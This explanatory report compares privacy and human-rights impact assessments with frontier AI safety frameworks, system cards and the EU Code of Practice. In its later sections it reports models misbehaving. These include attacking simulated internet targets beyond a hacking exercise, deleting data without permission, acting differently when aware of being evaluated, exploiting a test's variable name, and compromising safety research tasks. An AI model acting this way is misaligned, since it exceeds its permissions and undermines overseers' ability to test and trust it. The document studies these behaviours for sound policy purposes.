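| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Privacy | Environment | Labour | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
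| Google | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.0 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.32 |

Privacy is the most relevant column for a DPIA, and the scores are low. The 22 models in the sample released between April and June 2025 had an average privacy score of zero. The average rose to 0.64 in the next quarter, so the scores have not simply declined. Reporting on environmental impact fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023, although some developers had shown that they could provide it. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned labour conditions.

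The gap between developers and outsiders is probably smaller than the two averages suggest. Reuel and colleagues scored developers' reports on every topic, with a zero for any they omitted, but found outside studies by searching for each topic, so an outsider who never studied privacy would not have been counted as a zero. The scores also measure how much detail a report contains, not how good the test was. The searches ended in October 2025, so they miss the most recent models, and they did not cover dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons.

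Still, the study shows which gaps outsiders can fill. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for bias, and many researchers do. But outsiders cannot find out where the training data came from or how much its labellers earned unless the developer discloses this.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said companies avoided reporting their environmental impact because they did not want to look bad. Ten interviews cannot establish how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that better forms will not produce much evidence if filling them in is voluntary.

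### What an American state may demand

In the United States, a legal duty to assess may conflict with the Constitution. Courts have blocked the DPIA duty in California's 2022 law on children's online services for this reason. The law, modelled partly on the UK's design code, would have required a company to consider whether a new service's design could expose children to harmful content, plan how to reduce the risks, and give the assessment to the state's attorney general on request.

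NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the state's power to restrict speech or compel it. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the DPIA duty probably did both, because a company would have to give its opinion on what might harm children and would then be under pressure to restrict lawful content on the state's behalf. The court thought California had less restrictive options, such as educating parents and children or encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters.

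The court upheld the block on the DPIA duty and sent much of the rest of the law back to the lower court, which blocked the whole law again in March 2025. California appealed, and the status of that appeal in late 2026 is unclear. These rulings were preliminary. They addressed whether NetChoice was likely to win and do not finally settle the law.

Supporters of the block see the duty as a serious danger. *The Copia Institute Tells The Ninth Circuit* (Techdirt, 2024) reports that the institute, a think tank connected with the news site, asked the court to uphold the block. The concern is reasonable, because if a state can require a company to say which books or conversations are harmful, a hostile official can use the answers to pressure the company over material about religion or sexuality. But an assessment of a companion chatbot would miss most of what might hurt a child if it left out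 the content of the chatbot's conversations.

A state can probably demand facts more easily than opinions. In its 2024 ruling, the Ninth Circuit contrasted the DPIA duty with a rule requiring companies to disclose how many privacy requests they received. Virginia has required assessments of targeted advertising and profiling since 2023, according to Rijo. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a federal court refused xAI's request to block a California law on disclosing the contents of AI training data, and xAI has appealed.

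Courts may also allow rules about a product's design. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, a judge in August 2026 again refused to block California's restrictions on algorithmic feeds for children, reasoning that algorithms that predict what will interest a child are not protected speech. The ruling helps states that want to regulate features, but it does not settle whether a state can require a company to write an opinion about them. A company's assessment of its chatbot's answers may be protected speech even if the answers themselves are not.

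A state could require a company to run specified tests and report the results, such as how often its chatbot gave a child the wrong emergency number, without asking the company whether the chatbot is harmful. Companies might object that the choice of tests reflects the state's opinion, and no court has yet ruled on such a law for chatbots. But the results would be more useful to parents than a one-word risk rating, and easier for others to check.

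## Using these assessments as a template for frontier models

Developers of frontier models already have their own procedures for judging a model's dangers before release. These procedures grew out of concern about weapons, hacking and loss of human control, dangers that a DPIA would mostly miss.

### Thresholds, system cards and outside tests

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises to add particular safeguards. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, applies two thresholds, High and Critical, to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and writing working attacks on them without human help.

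On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, with the evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The tests in the card are much more concrete than anything in the DPIAs for My AI or Copilot. For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI gave Astra 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures that are not available online. Twelve experts with doctorates had answered the same questions, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%.

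Outside institutes also tested the model before release. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which it appeared to have internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet, for example by trying to plant malicious code in other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it still attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs.

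Other developers publish similar documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. The Fable version is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

### The EU Code and the state laws

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety and security part of it. A developer that signs must go through four steps before putting a model on the market:

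1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios for each.
2. Analyse each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model and estimating the risk.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria already written into its framework.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The developer must also run lighter tests at set points during development. It must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release, as the law firm BCLP explains. It must report serious incidents quickly, within two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

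The underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and recall them were to start a year later. The Digital Omnibus postponed the FRIA duty, which is in a different chapter of the Act. Most large Western developers signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

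In the United States, the main duties come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, is due to take effect in January 2027.

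The table sets these procedures against the older ones.

| | Developer's framework and system card | EU Code | SB 53 | DPIA | HRIA | CRIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty-holder** | The developer, by its own policy | Developers that sign | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | The controller | No one by law | No company directly |
| **Trigger** | A possible threshold; release | Set points in development; release; major changes | Release; incidents; internal use | Likely high-risk use of personal data | The company's decision | A plan that may affect children |
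| **Evidence required** | Tests the developer chooses | Model tests, scenarios, incident data | What the developer's framework promises | A reasoned description; no tests | Research and interviews | Research and consultation |
| **Treatment of uncertainty** | OpenAI adds safeguards if it cannot rule a threshold out | Precautionary principle | Left to the developer | Ranks for likelihood and severity | Most severe harms first | No set method |
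| **Affected people heard** | No standard step | Encouraged | Not required | "Where appropriate" | Expected | Expected |
| **Outside review** | By invitation | AI Office; independent testers, with exceptions | State receives summaries and incident reports | Regulator, if residual risk is high or on demand | None required | None required |
| **Power to stop release** | The developer | The Commission, under the AI Act | None; fines up to $1 million per violation | The regulator | None | None |
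| **Updating** | New card for a new model | Framework review at least yearly; new assessment after major changes | Framework review yearly | When the risk changes | Continuing due diligence | No fixed rule |
| **Publication** | Usual practice | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Framework and model report | Not required | Optional | Recommended |

### A system card read as a DPIA

Filling in a DPIA for GPT-6 Astra using only its system card can show how the two traditions fit together. The table uses the four headings of Article 35(7). An entry counts as empty if the card has no section on the subject.

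| DPIA heading | What the card supplies | What stays empty |
|---|---|---|
| Description | OpenAI trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them to reduce personal information; some tests use conversations from ChatGPT users | Sources of the personal data; how much remained after filtering; retention periods; numbers of users and of teenagers |
| Necessity and proportionality | Benefits for teenagers; fewer needless refusals | Why OpenAI needs each kind of personal data; whether less data or less monitoring would do |
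| Risks to people | Tests on self-harm, emotional reliance, invented facts and agents that leak data | Discrimination; memorised personal data; how often each harm occurs in normal use |
| Safeguards and compliance | Training for under-18s, parental tools, approval before purchases, monitoring of agents | Legal basis; how people can object to the use of their data or correct it |

The description is the least detailed part. OpenAI's card describes the training data in a single sentence, which the ICO would not have accepted from Snap. The missing details may be in OpenAI's privacy policy or in a confidential DPIA, so their absence from the card doesn't show that the company broke the law. But a school or ministry that buys a product built on Astra could not complete its own DPIA from the card.

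The section on risks is much fuller, but still hard to turn into ratings. OpenAI gave Astra office tasks designed to tempt it into mistakes. When instructed to ask for approval before risky actions, Astra leaked data in 4.5% of the relevant tests, compared with 8.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor cannot enter 4.5% as the likelihood of a leak, because OpenAI deliberately made the tasks unusually difficult. OpenAI has left others to work out what its published tests mean for an ordinary user, while Snap published no tests to support its ratings.

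Filling in the form also shows that many of OpenAI's safeguards use personal data, a problem that neither procedure handles well by itself. The company monitors every session in which outside customers let Astra use tools, including the model's written reasoning. It predicts which users are under 18, combines warning signs from different conversations, and makes the model more cautious with users flagged as high-risk. These measures may prevent serious harm, but a false flag could stop a nurse from getting an answer about an overdose.

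Anthropic faces a similar conflict. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must let the company keep their data for 30 days to use Fable. A DPIA would require Anthropic to justify keeping the data for 30 days instead of seven, while in a safety framework longer retention may simply look like a stronger safeguard.

### What transfers

The duty to assess before launch is worth keeping, but starting just before launch is too late for a frontier model. The EU Code addresses this by requiring tests during development and a confirmed framework at least two weeks before release. A DPIA done that close to release would probably record decisions already made, as privacy professionals told Wairimu and colleagues.

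The practice of naming an owner also transfers easily. The Code requires developers to assign responsibility for each part of the risk process, with oversight by senior management where appropriate. The assessment should name the person who can delay a release as well as the team that runs the tests. Snap had to rely on an executive's later memory of meetings, and a signed and dated decision would be better evidence.

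A written rating of residual risk is useful for the same reason, provided it comes with the test result behind it and a note of what the test left out. The developer should also give separate ratings for different groups. OpenAI tested Astra's answers to under-18s in six categories and found improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol in all of them. Some of the test messages come from real conversations, so they are likely to contain words teenagers use. A child rights assessor would still want to know how the results differ by language and whether children think the six categories are the right ones.

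Prior consultation may be the most valuable feature to borrow, but it should not depend on the controller's own rating, which let Snap avoid the duty. A frontier law could require consultation as soon as a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a published capability threshold. OpenAI reached that point with Astra almost four weeks before release. A developer could still design weak tests, but outside testers could repeat them, unlike a rating based on discussion in a meeting.

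The American government already intervenes without such a procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) records that the company first released those models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software company Bike4Mind, reports that access to both models stopped in the same month after a US export-control directive. Governments can therefore delay or interrupt a release, but companies and the public would be better served by a rule specifying when this will happen, how long it can last and what reasons officials must give.

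A serious objection is that regulatory review would be too slow. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A regulator using the full fourteen weeks that the GDPR allows for complex cases would still have been reviewing the first model when its successor was ready. A shorter deadline would work only if officials had followed the tests during development and had their own technical staff.

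Consulting the people affected is also harder than with a classroom tool, because a frontier model could affect almost anyone. It is still possible to consult people about particular risks. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the people who maintain that software and the hospitals that depend on it would know how long it takes to install a fix, which matters a great deal when deciding how quickly to release the model. The EU Code encourages developers to involve civil society and other stakeholders but does not require it.

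DPIAs should be published, as system cards are. A card of several hundred pages can still mislead someone who reads only the summary. A review described in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had reported several declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline, including that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. But the reviewers could make this criticism because Anthropic had published the results, whereas nobody outside the ICO could have reviewed Snap's DPIA in the same way.

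### What a frontier assessment has to add

A DPIA describes what an organisation plans to do with a product. For a frontier model, assessors also need to know what the model can do if someone uses it in a way the developer never planned. Capability tests are meant to measure this. OpenAI runs some of these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse, because a refusal would hide the ability being tested.

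The developer must also decide in advance what result would change its plans. OpenAI used four tests with unpublished or specialist data to look for Critical ability in biology.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered viral shells will assemble | 0.60 or more | 0.53 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.60 or more | 0.40 |
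| Ranking how well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 or more | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria will evolve | 9.40 or less | 12.58 |

Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds. That is reassuring, but OpenAI acknowledges that three of them were difficult to set. It set them using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. Some changes are necessary. For example, OpenAI retired an earlier test partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a software variable's name that each question had exactly one right answer. But a developer that can move a threshold after seeing the score has much the same freedom as a controller that corrects its own residual risk rating. The developer should publish the threshold before testing and explain any later change.

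Assessments also have to cover a developer's internal use of its models. OpenAI tightened its controls after earlier models misbehaved seriously in what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. Difficult hacking tests were central to the incident. An assessment timed to a public launch would come too late to prevent this kind of harm. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its developer's intentions, before staff could use it. It also restricted early access and monitored all sessions in which the model used tools.

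To see what staff might face, OpenAI had Astra repeat the next step of 54,218 past internal tasks in a simulation. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of them for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate of 0.06%, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags.

Rare and severe harms need a separate method, since a three-by-three matrix can rank them below smaller ones. Testing is only a limited help, because a model that fails in none of *n* independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in none of 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm this would cause. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.015%, or 150 failures in a million similar tasks.

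Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in normal use. Apollo had three days for its tests and found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The problem seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version showed more signs of knowing it was being tested.

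An assessor can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened by breaking it into steps. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with a biological attack, its safeguards fail 1% of the time, and in one in 1,000 of those failures the help makes a plan succeed that would otherwise have failed. Multiplying these gives 0.01 attacks a year, or one in a century on average. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. These numbers are invented, and a real assessor would have to give a wide range for each. But the calculation shows which assumption matters most and what would change the answer. If testers found that the safeguards failed 10% of the time, the expected toll would be ten times higher, while the attack might still be rated "unlikely" in a risk matrix.

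The EU Code moves in this direction by requiring scenarios and an estimate for each systemic risk. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether developers do the estimates well, because the full reports go to the AI Office and the public is entitled at most to summaries.

### The dispute over fundamental rights in the EU Code

The Code sets out which risks every signatory must assess. Its third draft, from March 2025, put discrimination, privacy and other risks to fundamental rights on a separate, optional list. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, objected to this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

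The disagreement is partly about the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights only if the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. According to CDT, the drafters took this to mean that the most advanced abilities must cause the harm. They tended to leave out prejudiced output and leaks of personal data because older, weaker models can produce these too. CDT replied that a widely used model increases existing harms because it reaches more people. It also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that finding holds for current models, at least some discrimination grows with capability.

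The drafters argued that other laws dealt with these risks better, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's rules for finished systems. CDT went through these laws and found gaps in each. For instance, a company that builds a marking tool for schools must manage only the risks it can reduce through the tool's design or by giving users technical information. If the tool is biased because of the underlying model, the company may be unable to remove the bias, and the model's developer would have no duty under the Code to look for it.

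In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society participants added that including rights only "on an informational basis" would make the Code a poor model for later technical standards. CDT also pointed out that outside assessors would examine only the risks the developer had selected. If a developer left out discrimination, the assessors would not test for it.

There is still a reasonable case for a short list. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons takes specialists, unpublished data and weeks of work, and a developer that had to examine every right in the same depth might examine none of them properly. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the final Code that these assessments take significant time and money, and that the effort should be proportionate to the risk. Severe harms such as a pandemic also cannot be undone, while a regulator can order a company to correct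 a biased hiring tool. (Someone who lost a job because of the tool may see this differently.)

The final Code, published in July 2025, is a compromise. It names four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides which other risks are systemic by listing possible risks and analysing their characteristics. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the developer must consider risks to fundamental rights when compiling that list.

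A signatory must therefore consider discrimination but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk, in which case the detailed duties do not apply. This only partly answers CDT's objection, because the company again decides how much scrutiny it receives. The argument that other laws fill the gap is now somewhat stronger for ChatGPT, because OpenAI must assess the service's effects on fundamental rights under the Digital Services Act. It is no stronger for a model that reaches people mainly through other companies' products.

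CDT is right that developers should have to test for harms that only they can correct. Tests for prejudice and memorised personal data take little work compared with tests for biological weapons. The Code could require a basic set of these tests for every model and reserve the most intensive work for the four named risks.

### Turning human rights criteria into tests

Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) propose such tests in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, adapting the criteria of the UN Guiding Principles so that researchers can measure them in a model's output. The assessor picks a setting and a task in which the model could harm someone's rights, then uses the rate of bad answers to estimate likelihood, a score for how bad each answer is to estimate scale, and differences between groups to help estimate scope. They do not measure remediability because it depends on the organisation using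 the model. For example, an editor may correct a false report before publication, but no editor checks a chatbot's answer before the user reads it.

In one test of this approach, five models wrote news articles about Donald Trump's false claim in 2024 that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating people's pets. A model could do badly by repeating the claim as fact, leaving it out, or denying it without evidence. Each would affect readers' access to information, and repeating the claim as fact could also harm Haitian immigrants. A newspaper could use such a test to choose between models, and repeat it after an update.

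The method is harder to apply to a frontier model as a whole. Raman and colleagues insist that assessors need a specific setting, which raises the same problem that stopped the Dutch IAMA of Copilot. A developer would have to choose perhaps 50 settings out of thousands, and might choose those in which its model does well. Regulators or civil society groups could choose some of them instead.

Reuel and colleagues separate tests of a model's basic properties, such as prejudice in its answers, from studies of its effects on society, such as discrimination in hiring. Another limit is that the tests can indicate a risk of such effects but cannot show that they have happened. For example, a model might describe job applicants from one group less favourably in a test, but employers might use it only to schedule interviews.

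The method also works best for harms that occur often enough to count. Raman and colleagues combine how often a model gives a bad answer with how often people use it for that task, an approach that suits misinformation in the news. Requests for help with a biological weapon are rare, but one bad answer could do more harm than a million misleading articles. Developers would therefore need capability thresholds as well as these tests.

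More tests also take more time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and sharing those three days with human rights researchers would weaken both sets of results. Developers would have to give outsiders access earlier, while a model is still changing, and let them repeat the most important tests on the final version.
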